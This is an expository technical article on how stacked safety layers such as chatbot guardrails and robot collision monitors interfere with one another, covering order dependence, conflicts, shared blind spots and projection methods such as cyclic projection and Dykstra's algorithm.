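# How stacked safety layers interfere with one another

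## What is a safety layer, and what counts as interference?

A safety layer is a component that checks or changes an input, an output, an action or a model in order to enforce a rule. Engineers seldom rely on just one to keep a system within safe limits. A company that runs a chatbot may filter the user's message, train the model to decline certain requests, and filter the reply. A warehouse robot may have a planner that steers around shelves, a limiter on its acceleration, and an emergency stop underneath both. Safety engineers call this stacking defence in depth. Any one layer will sometimes fail, so several together should leave fewer failures than one.

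Different teams often build the layers and test each against its own rule. Layers that pass those tests can still fail when combined. Software engineers call the general problem feature interaction. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the textbook case of a telephone system in which call forwarding and call waiting, developed separately, both try to handle the same call when the line is busy. It also describes a house where separate controllers run the heater, the ceiling fan and the windows. Each controller can work as designed while the fan blows the warm air out of the open window.

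### Constraints, gates and correctors

A constraint is a rule that divides possible outputs or actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For example, a robot may be forbidden to drive forward with an obstacle 40 centimetres ahead, and a chatbot may be forbidden to print a customer's card number. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) defines a constraint on text as a function π that returns 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for any other. A layer is the mechanism that enforces a constraint, and either can fail without the other. A filter may let through outputs that violate a sensible rule, and two filters that work perfectly may enforce rules that conflict.

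A gate lets an item through unchanged or blocks it. In the commercial moderation services that Kuamr and colleagues describe, a classifier computes a risk score S(y) for an output y and compares it with a threshold τ:

G(y) = y if S(y) ≤ τ, and G(y) = nothing otherwise.

A corrector changes what it receives so that the result meets the constraint. Sometimes a single setting determines whether a layer is a gate or a corrector. LangChain's *Guardrails*, the documentation of a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a layer that looks for personal data such as e-mail addresses and card numbers. The layer acts as a gate when set to "block", raising an error if it finds any such data. Setting it to "mask" makes it a corrector, which hides all but the last digits of a card number and passes the rest of the message along.

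Nav2's *Using Collision Monitor*, a tutorial for a robot navigation package, shows both kinds on one machine. The monitor checks a small zone in front of the robot and a larger one around it. When more than three laser points fall in the larger zone, the monitor cuts the commanded speed to 30%, which is a correction. When the points fall in the smaller zone, it discards the command and stops the robot. The stop is itself a command to move at speed zero, and it serves as the fallback, a fixed output or action used when nothing else passes.

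Blocking an action is not always safe. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) split a safety filter into a monitor that evaluates a proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a recovery action, and a rule for switching between the proposed and recovery actions. They argue that guardrails on language models typically have only the monitor, so the system refuses when the monitor flags an action. Refusal may be enough when the output is text, but if an agent is driving a car toward an obstacle, refusing to steer does not make the car safe.

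*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) provides two standards for judging a layer. It studies monitors that watch a running program, and extends earlier work on monitors that could only halt the program to ones that can also suppress or insert actions. A mechanism is sound if all its output obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of whatever already obeyed the rule. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a layer that emits the same approved output for every input is sound, even though it is almost useless.

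### In a row or side by side

Serial composition runs layers one after another, each on the output of the one before. In the chatbot example in agentgateway's *Multi-layered guardrails*, the first layer rejects requests that contain social security numbers, card numbers or e-mail addresses, then a moderation model checks the remaining requests, and a custom check follows. On the Nav2 robot, speed commands pass through a smoother and then the collision monitor.

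Parallel composition runs layers on the same input and combines their verdicts or outputs. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, Amazon's cloud service evaluates each user message against every configured policy at once, and an intervention produces a fixed "blocked" message instead of a reply. The robot's collision monitor can likewise hold many zones at the same time. According to Nav2's *Collision Monitor*, the most aggressive action takes priority, so a stop overrides a 50% slowdown, which overrides a 10% one.

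In a serial stack, layers do not always run in the order they are listed. LangChain runs the checks before the model from first to last and the checks after it from last to first, whereas agentgateway runs its checks on the reply in the order listed. An operator who moves a list of layers from one product to the other may reverse the order of the reply checks without noticing. Whether the reversal matters depends on what the layers do.

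### A cap and a rounding rule

For example, two correctors might act on whole numbers. Layer A enforces a maximum of 10 by lowering any larger number to 10. Layer B enforces multiples of 4 by rounding any other number up to the next multiple. Each layer is sound and transparent by itself.

Both orders fail when the input is 11. If A runs first, it lowers 11 to 10, and B then rounds 10 up to 12, which breaks the cap. If B runs first, it rounds 11 up to 12, and A then lowers 12 to 10, which is not a multiple of 4. Yet the constraints are compatible, meaning that some numbers satisfy both. The joint solution is the output nearest to the original that satisfies all the constraints at once, which here is 8. The chain cannot reach 8 from 11, because A never lowers a number below 10 and B never lowers one at all.

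| Input | A, then B | B, then A | Joint solution | Two gates with the same constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 | blocked |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 12 | 10 | 8 | blocked |
| 11 | 12 | 10 | 8 | blocked |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 8 | blocked |

The example contains two faults. Order dependence means the same layers give different results when run in a different order, here 12 or 10. Undoing means a later layer breaks a constraint that an earlier one enforced, as B does when it raises A's 10 to 12. Both faults appear for every input above 8 and for no others, so a tester who tried only inputs up to 8 would miss them.

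When layers run in sequence, the last layer's constraint holds. The robot navigation software Nav2 requires the collision monitor to be the last component to process speed commands, because the monitor is responsible for safety. A smoother placed after it could turn an emergency stop into a gradual one. With the monitor last, however, an abrupt stop breaks the smoothness that the smoother provided, so fixing the order determines which constraint holds but does not preserve both.

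Order dependence can also occur when neither layer undoes the other's work. Suppose a chatbot stack contains a corrector that masks card numbers and a gate that rejects any message containing one. If the corrector runs first, a message with a card number passes the gate in masked form. If the gate runs first, the user gets a rejection. No card number gets through in either order. But when two correctors always meet their own constraints and one undoes the other's work, swapping them always changes the result. If both orders gave the same output, that output would satisfy both constraints, since each corrector runs last in one of the orders, and so neither would have undone the other's work.

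### Why the order of gates does not matter

Replace A and B with gates that enforce the same two constraints, and the order dependence disappears. The number 11 fails both checks, 12 fails the cap, and 8 passes both, whichever gate comes first. This holds for all ideal gates, which is to say gates whose verdict depends only on the item and which all receive the same unchanged item. A gate that passes an item hands on exactly what it received, so the next gate judges what it would have judged in first position. Once any gate blocks, nothing is left to pass on. The stack therefore lets y through only if

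π₁(y) × π₂(y) × … × πₙ(y) = 1,

and a product does not depend on the order of its factors. The order of the gates can still affect running costs, and it can affect which refusal message the user reads.

A miss is something harmful that a layer or stack lets through, and a false refusal is a harmless request that gets no answer. A stack of ideal gates misses an item only if every gate misses it, but it refuses a harmless request if any gate does. Adding a gate can therefore never create a miss or remove a false refusal. The last column of the table shows the drawback of gates, which return nothing for an input of 11 although 8 was available.

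Correctors come with no such assurance, because a corrector hands on something new, and the next layer works on an item that its designers may never have considered. Layer A alone turns 11 into 10, which respects the cap, but adding B breaks the cap. Kästner and colleagues describe the same problem in blogging software, where one plugin fills in a weather tag and another converts a colon followed by a closing bracket. The tag ends in those two characters, so if the second plugin runs first, it mangles the tag. A tighter specification is hard to write. Nobody could chain the plugins if each required the original post as its input, and if each had to allow for any earlier change, its author could promise nothing definite about the result. The number of potential interactions also grows exponentially with the number of plugins.

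Some correctors don't interfere with one another. A cap of 10 and a cap of 7 give 7 in either order when the input is 11, because lowering a number cannot break an upper limit. Applying the strictest zone's speed limit to the robot works for the same reason, since a speed low enough for that zone is low enough for the others.

Running correctors in parallel does not avoid the problem. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* recommends running rails (NVIDIA's name for such layers) in parallel when they are independent checks on a chatbot. It warns that rails which change the input can give wrong results in parallel, because the outcome depends on timing, and advises running those in sequence. A fixed sequence removes the dependence on timing, but the result can still be wrong, since A followed by B always turns 11 into 12.

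### When no answer exists

If the cap is lowered to 3 and a third constraint requires the number to be positive, no number qualifies, because the smallest positive multiple of 4 is 4. This is a conflict, meaning that no output or action satisfies all the constraints at once. An engineer who checked the constraints in pairs would miss it, because any two are compatible: 0 is a multiple of 4 below the cap, 1 is positive and below the cap, and 4 is a positive multiple of 4.

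In a conflict, no output satisfies every constraint, so a stack of ideal gates blocks everything, and a stack of correctors keeps producing outputs that each break at least one constraint. Reordering the layers or improving the search for a joint solution cannot help. Someone has to relax a constraint, rank the constraints, or accept a fallback that meets only some of them.

Some engineers use "conflict" more loosely. In *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (2023), two features of a drone conflict if they act on an overlapping part of the environment. A safe-landing feature and a delivery planner conflict because both steer the drone's next movement. By that definition, the cap of 10 and the rounding rule would conflict too, although 8 satisfies both. The narrower sense distinguishes cases where a better way of combining the layers would find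 an answer from cases where no answer exists, which need a different remedy.

### Interference and shared blind spots

Layers interfere when they change one another's effect. A stack can also fail without interference if its layers share a blind spot. For example, two gates might both enforce "at most 10" and both miss numbers written as words, so "eleven" passes both. Neither gate changes what the other receives, and removing one would not change the other's result.

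The arithmetic of shared blind spots is familiar from older branches of safety engineering. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, treats two barriers that fail with probabilities q₁ and q₂ when nothing defeats them jointly, plus a common cause that defeats both with probability q_cc. The chance that both fail is then

P = q_cc + (1 − q_cc) q₁q₂.

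Suppose each of two barriers fails once in 100 times. Without a common cause, both fail together once in 10,000 times. A common cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises that rate to about 11 in 10,000, and nearly all of those joint failures come from the common cause. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that techniques with exactly the same failure modes give no more protection together than one of them gives alone.

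Layers built on AI models are obvious candidates for this kind of failure. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) notes that models from different suppliers can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, so a guardrail built on one model may fail along with the model it supervises. How often layers in real stacks miss the same things has to be measured, and *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for a stack of seven safeguards around a single language model.

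Using different kinds of layers is the natural remedy for shared blind spots, but it does not prevent interference. The cap and the rounding rule have nothing in common and still spoil each other's work. An engineer can find shared blind spots by running each layer alone on the same items and comparing what they miss. This test cannot detect one layer undoing another's work, because that happens only when a layer acts on something another layer has changed.

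## When does a later layer undo what an earlier one guaranteed?

An engineer can often predict undoing from the rules alone, before building the stack. Write A for the set of outputs that satisfy the earlier constraint, and T(x) for what the later layer makes of an output x. The constraint survives the later layer exactly when

T(x) is in A for every x in A.

If this condition holds, T keeps every acceptable output acceptable, so it does not matter which one the earlier layer passes on. If it fails, T moves some acceptable output x out of A. An earlier layer that leaves acceptable outputs unchanged will pass x on, and the stack will then return a violation. The test depends only on the earlier constraint and the later layer, not on how the earlier layer makes its corrections.

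A gate never undoes an earlier guarantee, because it doesn't change the value. Rounding up to a multiple of 4 can undo a cap of 10, since 10 becomes 12. Raising the cap to 12 fixes this. No number up to 12 rounds up to more than 12, and the cap reduces larger multiples of 4 to 12, which is also a multiple of 4. Both constraints then hold whichever layer runs first.

The test can give different results depending on which layer runs second. Suppose the second layer rounds down instead of up, and the cap is 10 again. Rounding down never pushes a capped number above 10, but capping can break the rounding rule, as when it turns 12 into 10. Running the cap first and the rounding second therefore always gives a number that satisfies both.

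In a longer stack, every guarantee holds if each layer preserves the constraints set by all earlier layers. Ten layers require 45 checks, one for each pair. One failed check does not prove that the stack fails, because the layers in between may never pass on the input that breaks the constraint.

*One Gate Is Not Enough* (2026) applies two correctors to the actions of AI agents, one for evidence and one for resources, and compares the results in both orders. The orders gave different results at 86 of 243 grid points, about 35%. The paper's remedy is to always apply the evidence corrector first. It adds that a fixed order is not a general solution for three or more correctors, because applying one can make an earlier one relevant again. Two orders can give different results without a violation, and geometry can be used to tell when there is one.

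### Moving to the nearest acceptable point

Many correctors in robotics and machine learning work on lists of numbers, such as the speeds of several motors or the changes to a model's parameters. Such a list is a point in space, and a constraint is a region of that space. A projection is the corrector that moves a point to the nearest point satisfying a constraint. For a region C,

P(x) = the point c in C for which the distance ‖x − c‖ is smallest.

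A single projection onto the region where all the constraints hold would give the joint solution. Projection methods instead handle the constraints one at a time because, as Censor and Zaknoon (2018) explain in *Algorithms and Convergence Results of Projection Methods for Inconsistent Feasibility Problems*, projecting onto each individual region is easier than projecting onto their intersection.

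The theory is simplest for convex regions, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. A convex region that includes its boundary has exactly one nearest point to any x. If it had two, their midpoint would also be in the region and would be closer to x. The multiples of 4 are not convex, and two of them, 8 and 12, are equally close to 10.

A half-plane is everything on one side of a straight line. Its constraint has the form a·x ≤ α, where x is the whole point and a·x means a₁x₁ + a₂x₂. The vector a, called the normal, points straight out of the allowed side, at right angles to the boundary. A point that satisfies the constraint stays where it is. For any other point, the shortest way back runs straight across to the boundary, against the direction of a, so the projection has the form x − ta for some positive t. It must land on the boundary, which gives

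a·(x − ta) = α, and so t = (a·x − α) / ‖a‖².

No other boundary point is as close, because reaching it would also take a sideways step along the line, and by Pythagoras's theorem that step only adds distance. The full formula is therefore

P(x) = x if a·x ≤ α, and P(x) = x − [(a·x − α) / ‖a‖²] a otherwise.

With more than two coordinates the region is called a half-space, and the formula stays the same.

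### The rule for two half-spaces

Suppose a point x satisfies a·x ≤ α, and the next layer projects it onto b·x ≤ β. If x already satisfies that constraint too, nothing happens. Otherwise the layer produces x′ = x − sb, where s = (b·x − β) / ‖b‖² is positive. Taking the product with a shows what this does to the earlier constraint:

a·x′ = a·x − s(a·b).

Whether the later layer can undo the earlier one's guarantee depends on the sign of a·b, which is positive when the angle between the two normals is less than 90° and negative when it is greater.

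- If a·b ≥ 0, then a·x′ is no larger than a·x, and the earlier constraint survives.
- If a·b < 0, the correction pushes the point towards the earlier boundary, and the constraint breaks when s|a·b| is larger than the remaining margin α − a·x.
- If a·b = 0, the later correction leaves a·x exactly as it was. Each layer then makes the same correction whether it runs first or second, so the order is irrelevant.

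A projection puts every point it moves exactly on the boundary, leaving no margin. So if a·b is negative and both layers have to act on the same input, the later layer will always break the earlier layer's constraint.

The one exception is a cap and a floor on the same quantity, such as x ≤ 10 and x ≥ 2. Their normals are opposite, so the product is negative, but raising 1 to 2 does not break the cap, and no number violates both limits. Ouyang (2020), in *Projecting onto intersections of halfspaces and hyperplanes*, proves that two compatible limits with parallel boundaries always yield the joint solution in a single pass.

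When the boundaries cross, a negative product means that the allowed region narrows to an acute corner. *PoSafeNet* (2026), which builds safety projections into neural networks, ranks some constraints above others and leaves the rest unranked. It has to rule out such corners, so its safety theorem for mixing different orders assumes that projecting onto one unranked constraint does not violate another. This assumption is equivalent to the survival test. *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes a safety filter for a robot with many joints that also projects onto one half-space after another. Its constraints come from the robot's surroundings, so it cannot assume that acute corners are absent, and the paper acknowledges that a later projection can reintroduce a violation of an earlier constraint.

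### A case where each order breaks a constraint

Let (x, y) be the forward speeds of a machine's left and right motors. Layer A prevents the right motor from running forward, so y ≤ 0. Layer B prevents the left motor from running faster than the right, so x ≤ y. The constraints have normals a = (0, 1) and b = (1, −1), so a·b = −1. A planner proposes (2, 1), which violates both constraints.

If A runs first, it lowers y to 0 and passes (2, 0) to B. The left motor is now 2 units faster than the right one. B makes the smallest change that closes the gap, lowering x by 1 and raising y by 1, so the stack returns (1, 1). This reverses A's change to y, and the right motor runs forward at speed 1, as the planner proposed.

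If B runs first, it turns (2, 1) into (1.5, 1.5), and A then lowers y to 0. The stack returns (1.5, 0), with the left motor 1.5 units faster than the right. The gap was 1 in the planner's proposal, so the two safety layers have made this violation larger.

The joint solution is (0, 0), with both motors stopped. Together the constraints require x ≤ y ≤ 0, so neither speed can be positive, and the origin is the permitted point nearest to (2, 1).

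A tester could easily miss the fault. If starting points are spread evenly around a circle centred on (0, 0), one eighth of them already satisfy both constraints, and the stack leaves them unchanged. Another half end at the joint solution, whichever layer runs first. The remaining three eighths, those with x > 0 and x + y > 0, end in a violation in either order. Some of these satisfied A at the start. For example, A leaves (1, −0.5) unchanged, but B then moves it to (0.25, 0.25), so the right motor runs forward although the planner never commanded it to. Ouyang's case analysis shows that this division is typical of acute corners, where a single pass returns either the exact joint solution or a point that breaks the constraint enforced first.

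Swapping the layers did not help, and it never removes the danger when both layers are projections onto convex regions. Suppose projecting onto region B keeps every point of region A inside A. Take any point x in B and let p be its projection onto A. If p lay outside B, projecting it onto B would give a point q that is closer than p to every point of B, including x. Since q would still be in A, this contradicts p being the nearest point of A to x. So p lies in B, and projecting onto A keeps every point of B inside B. Two projections onto convex regions therefore either preserve each other's constraints or can each break the other's. This result does not apply to the rounding example, because rounding down is not a projection and the multiples of 4 are not convex.

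### A case where both results are acceptable

Layer A still requires y ≤ 0, but layer B now requires x + y ≤ 0, so the two speeds must not add up to forward motion. The normals are (0, 1) and (1, 1), so a·b = 1. By the rule, neither layer will undo what the other did.

If A runs first on (1, 2), it lowers y to 0 and gives (1, 0). The speeds still sum to 1, so B subtracts 0.5 from each and returns (0.5, −0.5). If B runs first, it subtracts 1.5 from each speed to give (−0.5, 0.5), and A then lowers y to 0, which gives (−0.5, 0). These two results differ, and although both satisfy both constraints, neither is the joint solution.

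The joint solution is again (0, 0). For any permitted point, x + 2y equals (x + y) + y, which is at most 0. The squared distance from the proposal, (1, 2), is 5 − 2(x + 2y) + x² + y², so it is at least 5, its value at the origin. The smallest safe change is therefore about 2.24 units. The stack moved the proposal 2.55 units in one order and 2.5 in the other, which is 12 to 14% more than safety required.

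The excess arises because the corrections overlap. A lowers y as far as its own constraint requires, without allowing for B, and B then lowers y further. No layer in the stack reverses the excess. Sometimes one order avoids it. From (2, 1), applying B first reaches (0.5, −0.5), which already satisfies A and is the joint solution, while applying A first and then B leads to (1, −1). From (1, 2), neither order avoids the excess.

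The same overlap slows learning when engineers train a system by trial and error under safety constraints. Some training methods compute the step that most improves performance and then project it onto each constraint's half-space in turn. According to *LOCU* (2026), when the normals of these half-spaces are correlated, the final step shrinks and depends on the order of the projections. Each projection can remove part of the improvement, which makes the updates overly conservative.

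The table puts the two cases beside one in which the normals are at right angles.

| Layer A | Layer B | a·b | Start | A, then B | B, then A | Joint solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 0 | x ≤ y | −1 | (2, 1) | (1, 1), breaks A | (1.5, 0), breaks B | (0, 0) |
| y ≤ 0 | x + y ≤ 0 | 1 | (1, 2) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0) | (0, 0) |
| y ≤ 0 | x ≤ 0 | 0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

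### When projections commute

In the table's last row, the layers limit separate coordinates. A changes only y, and B neither reads nor changes y, so neither can affect the other's constraint or the size of the other's correction. This holds for any number of coordinates with a separate limit on each, even if the limits are not convex. For example, one layer can cap x while another rounds y. The layers must read separate coordinates as well as change separate ones. The layer enforcing x ≤ y reads both speeds, which is why it interfered with a limit on y alone.

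A classical theorem extends this idea to subspaces, which are lines, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts through the origin. They represent equality constraints, such as "both motors run at the same speed". Two projections commute if they give the same result in either order for every input. Dao, Dizon and colleagues (2020), in *Constraint reduction reformulations for projection algorithms with applications to wavelet construction*, state the theorem in a form that includes the survival test. For two subspaces A and B, the following are equivalent:

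- the projections onto A and B commute;
- A survives the projection onto B;
- B survives the projection onto A;
- running one projection after the other gives the projection onto the intersection of A and B, which is the joint solution.

If the projections commute, either can run last with the same result. The output of a pass lies in the subspace of whichever projection ran last, so it must lie in both subspaces. Each correction is perpendicular to the subspace it projects onto, and therefore to the intersection of the two. The total displacement is then also perpendicular to the intersection, so the output is the point in the intersection nearest to the input. Conversely, every projection onto a subspace is a symmetric matrix, meaning that it equals its own transpose. If P_A P_B is such a projection, it equals its transpose, P_B P_A, so the projections commute.

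The walls and floor of a room illustrate the theorem. Dropping a point to the floor and then moving it straight to a wall gives the same result as doing so in the reverse order, because the planes meet at right angles. If a sloping roof replaces the wall, the order changes the result. In the failed motor example, the boundary lines y = 0 and x = y cross at 45°, so projecting (2, 1) onto both lines gives (1, 1) if y = 0 comes first and (1.5, 0) if x = y comes first.

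Whether two constraints are perpendicular depends on how the engineer measures distance. The robot filter in *Safety Control of a Hyper-redundant Robot via Adaptive Weighted Control Barrier Functions* uses a weighted distance, which counts changes in some coordinates more than changes in others. This is equivalent to transforming the half-spaces and projecting in the ordinary way, so interference depends on the sign of the transformed normals' dot product rather than the sign of a·b. Suppose the constraints are x + y ≤ 0 and x − y ≤ 0, whose normals are perpendicular under ordinary distance. If squared changes in x count four times as much as those in y, the nearest way to satisfy x − y ≤ 0 is mostly to raise y. That raises x + y, so the two layers now interfere. Changing the units of one coordinate can have the same effect.

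### Beyond straight boundaries

When a constraint has a curved boundary, the order of two layers can matter even if neither undoes the other's guarantee. Suppose two motors run at speeds x and y, neither may run backward, and the overall speed √(x² + y²) may not exceed 1. Bauschke, Bui and Wang (2017), in *Projecting onto the intersection of a cone and a sphere*, work through the proposal (1, −1). Removing the backward motion first gives (1, 0), which is already within the speed cap. Applying the cap first shrinks the proposal to about (0.71, −0.71), and removing the backward motion then leaves (0.71, 0). Both results are safe, but the second is 29% slower than necessary because the cap reduced the forward speed to allow for backward motion that the next layer removed.

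Bauschke and colleagues prove that applying the cap last always gives the joint solution when the other constraint is a convex cone, a convex region that contains every positive multiple of each of its points. The reverse order gives either the same point or a scaled-down version of it. Dao and colleagues find a similar asymmetry for a flat region A, such as a line or plane, and a convex region B. If A and B pass the survival test, projecting onto A and then B gives the joint solution, but the reverse order may not.

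A more general condition comes from Yu (2013), in *On Decomposing the Proximal Map*. Yu studies proximal maps, which replace a strict constraint with a penalty f and send a point y to the x that minimises

½‖x − y‖² + f(x).

If f is zero on the permitted points and infinite elsewhere, the map is a projection. Let g be the penalty of the earlier layer and f that of the later one, and write P_f for the later layer's map. The composition gives the joint solution if, for every x,

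∂g(P_f(x)) contains ∂g(x).

For a constraint, ∂g(x) is the set of directions from which the earlier projection could have brought a point to x. Inside the region it contains only the zero vector, since the projection doesn't move points that are already inside. On a flat boundary it contains the non-negative multiples of the outward normal, and outside the region it is empty. The condition therefore requires the later layer to keep every direction that was available before it acted. This is stricter than the survival test, which only requires the set not to become empty.

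Yu's condition works because a pass moves the input by two corrections. The later correction is justified at the final point because it ended there. If the earlier one is still justified there too, their sum satisfies the requirement for the joint solution. In the case that began at (1, 2), layer A moved the point to (1, 0), on the boundary of A's region, and B then moved it to (0.5, −0.5), inside that region. A's correction was no longer fully needed, so the condition failed. A speed cap that runs last meets the condition because shrinking a point towards the tip of a cone keeps it on the same face.

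Yu also shows that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, and proves that if an output is a single number, a projection onto an interval can run after any compatible convex constraint and still give the joint solution. With two or more numbers, the only projections with this property are those that permit every point and those that permit just one. Teams that build their layers separately therefore cannot safely add a useful projection last in two or more dimensions without checking what runs before it.

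The earlier layer can be redesigned to allow for the later one. *On a decomposition formula for the proximal operator* (2017) proves, under a technical condition, that a modified first step followed by the ordinary second one always gives the joint solution. Layer A enforces y ≤ 0 in both of the stacks above, but each stack needs a different modification. In the case that began at (1, 2), A would stop short of its limit, lowering y only to 1, and B would take (1, 1) to the origin. In the case that began at (2, 1), A would have to overshoot, pushing y down to −2 so that B's correction brought it back up to 0.

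## Does running the layers again and again fix the problem?

If one pass leaves a violation, an engineer can feed the output back into the first layer and run the stack again. When every layer is a projection, mathematicians call this cyclic projection, or alternating projection if there are only two layers. *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* (Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti, 2011) traces the idea to a method that Schwarz devised in the nineteenth century for differential equations. John von Neumann proved in 1933 that with two subspaces the process converges to the joint solution, and Halperin extended the proof to any number of subspaces in 1962. For convex regions, Bregman's theorem guarantees only that the process converges to some point that satisfies both constraints, which may not be the one nearest the original output, as *On Dykstra's algorithm* (Bauschke,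 Burachik and colleagues, 2020) explains.

### Why the violation shrinks but does not vanish

Take any point c that satisfies all the constraints, and suppose a layer moves x to p, the nearest point of its convex region. The angle at p between x and c is at least 90°, because otherwise some point on the segment from p to c would be closer to x. It follows that

‖p − c‖² ≤ ‖x − c‖² − ‖x − p‖².

So a layer never moves the point farther from c, even when it breaks another layer's constraint. Every move reduces the squared distance to c, which cannot fall below zero, so the moves must shrink towards zero.

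In the motor example that failed in both orders, layer A requires y ≤ 0, layer B requires x ≤ y, and the planner proposes (2, 1). The first pass ends at (1, 1). In the second pass, A moves the point to (1, 0) and B moves it to (0.5, 0.5). The third pass ends at (0.25, 0.25). After n passes, the right motor still runs forward at speed 2¹⁻ⁿ, which is about 0.002 after ten passes. The points converge to the joint solution, (0, 0), but never reach it.

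This is typical of two convex regions. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues cite a theorem by Luke, Teboulle and Thao that either the first pass ends at an acceptable point or no finite number of passes does. To see why, suppose A returns a point a, B moves it to b, which violates A's constraint, and A then moves b to a point a′ that satisfies both constraints. In the triangle formed by these points, the angles at b and a′ would both be at least 90°, because b is the nearest point of B's region to a, and a′ is the nearest point of A's region to b. No triangle has two such angles, so A cannot move b to a point that satisfies both constraints.

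An engineer can avoid this problem by leaving a margin. If A enforces y ≤ −0.01 instead of y ≤ 0, the points approach (−0.01, −0.01), and after eight rounds the stack returns about (−0.002, −0.002), which satisfies both original constraints. The output is slightly more cautious than necessary, and the method works only if the tightened constraints can still be satisfied together.

### The angle sets the speed

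When two boundary lines cross at an angle θ, projecting from one line onto the other multiplies the distance from the crossing by cos θ. A full round has two projections, so it multiplies the distance by cos² θ. The motor constraints meet at 45°, so each round halves the distance.

| Angle between the lines | Error left after each round | Rounds to cut the error to a thousandth |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | none | 1 |
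| 60° | 25% | 5 |
| 45° | 50% | 10 |
| 10° | 97% | 226 |
| 1° | 99.97% | about 22,700 |

Convergence is slow when the permitted region narrows to a thin sliver, because each layer then reverses nearly all of what the other did. In more dimensions, the speed depends on the Friedrichs angle, which is the smallest angle between a direction in one subspace and a direction in the other after removing the directions they share. *The rate of linear convergence of the Douglas-Rachford algorithm for subspaces* (2013) gives the squared cosine of this angle as the rate for two subspaces. *The rate of convergence in the method of alternating projections* (Badea, Grivaux and Müller, 2010) extends the angle to several subspaces. In infinitely many dimensions the angle can be zero, and according to *The Method of Alternating Projections* (2018) convergence can then be arbitrarily slow.

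When a stack has a fixed time limit, its designers therefore need to estimate the angle to know how many rounds are enough. If a robot's constraints change as it moves, the angle changes too.

### Acceptable but not nearest

Cyclic projection stops moving a point once it satisfies every constraint. In the earlier example, which starts from (1, 2) with the constraints y ≤ 0 and x + y ≤ 0, the first pass ends at (0.5, −0.5). That point satisfies both constraints, so further passes leave it there and never reach the joint solution, (0, 0).

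Repeating the layers does not remove order dependence either. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues combine the equality x + y = 1 with a box that keeps both numbers between −1 and 1, and start from (−2, −1). Projecting onto the line first gives (0, 1), which lies in the box and is the joint solution. Projecting onto the box first gives (−1, −1), and then projecting onto the line gives (0.5, 0.5). That point also satisfies both constraints, so the process stops there and never reaches the joint solution.

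### Dykstra's algorithm

The statistician Richard Dykstra published a remedy in 1983. It keeps one stored correction pᵢ for each layer i, starting at zero, and visits the layers in turn:

1. Add the layer's stored correction to the current point x, giving x + pᵢ.
2. Project the sum onto the layer's region. The result y becomes the current point.
3. Replace the stored correction with what the projection removed, x + pᵢ − y.

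Adding the correction back undoes the layer's previous change before the layer acts again. If other layers have since made part of that change unnecessary, the layer makes a smaller one. The table shows the first three rounds starting from (1, 2), where A enforces y ≤ 0 and B enforces x + y ≤ 0.

| Round and layer | Point after adding the correction back | Result | New stored correction |
|---|---|---|---|
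| 1, A | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 1, B | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| 2, A | (0.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| 2, B | (1, 0.5) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| 3, A | (0.25, 1.25) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 1.25) |
| 3, B | (1, 0.75) | (0.125, −0.125) | (0.875, 0.875) |

The points approach (0, 0), A's correction falls to (0, 1), and B's rises to (1, 1). This removes the overlap that made a single pass overshoot.

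At every step, the current point plus the stored corrections equals the original proposal. After the first round, for instance, (0.5, −0.5) + (0, 2) + (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 2). The total change therefore consists of one correction per layer, each pointing straight out of that layer's region. As with Yu's condition, the final point is the joint solution if all these corrections are justified at that point. Boyle and Dykstra proved in 1986 that the algorithm converges to the joint solution when the constraints are convex and compatible.

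*Dykstra's Algorithm, ADMM, and Coordinate Descent* (2017) describes the same procedure as a search over the corrections. In the example, A's correction is s(0, 1) and B's is t(1, 1), with s and t non-negative. The algorithm minimises

½‖(1, 2) − s(0, 1) − t(1, 1)‖²

by choosing the best s for the current t, then the best t for that s, and so on. The table gives s = 2, 1.5, 1.25 and t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, and both tend to 1.

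When the constraint sets are subspaces, Dykstra's algorithm produces the same points as cyclic projection, because each stored correction is perpendicular to its subspace and doesn't change where a point projects. The two methods also match in the motor example, where both start at (2, 1) and pass through (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.25, 0.25). Dykstra's algorithm converges to the nearest point there, but some violation remains after any finite number of steps.

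Dykstra's algorithm can also stall. Suppose A requires a speed of at least 0, B requires at least 1, and the proposal is −5. Cyclic projection reaches 1 in one pass. Under Dykstra's algorithm, A stores a correction of −5 that shrinks by 1 each round, so A returns 0 for six rounds before it returns 1. Bauschke, Burachik and colleagues prove that a stall can last arbitrarily long, depending on the starting point. A program that stops when a full round leaves the outputs of A and B unchanged would therefore stop during the stall, before the algorithm has converged.

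Vestini and Kempf (2025), in *Fast-Forwarding Stalling in Dykstra's Algorithm*, offer a repair for half-spaces. During a stall, each stored correction changes by the same amount every round, so dividing its size by that amount gives the number of rounds until it reaches zero. The program can then skip those rounds in one update. In their test on a line crossing a box, the ordinary algorithm stalled until round 16, while the modified one detected the stall at round 2 and skipped 14 rounds. They note that without such a repair, no number of rounds chosen in advance guarantees an output closer to the joint solution than the input was. This is a serious problem for a controller that must act every few milliseconds.

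### One solver for all the constraints

The alternative is to replace the separate layers with one optimisation problem that minimises ‖x − z‖², where z is the proposal, subject to every constraint at once. If the constraints are half-spaces, this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve. These solvers are usually iterative too, so both methods give approximate answers, each with its own tolerance.

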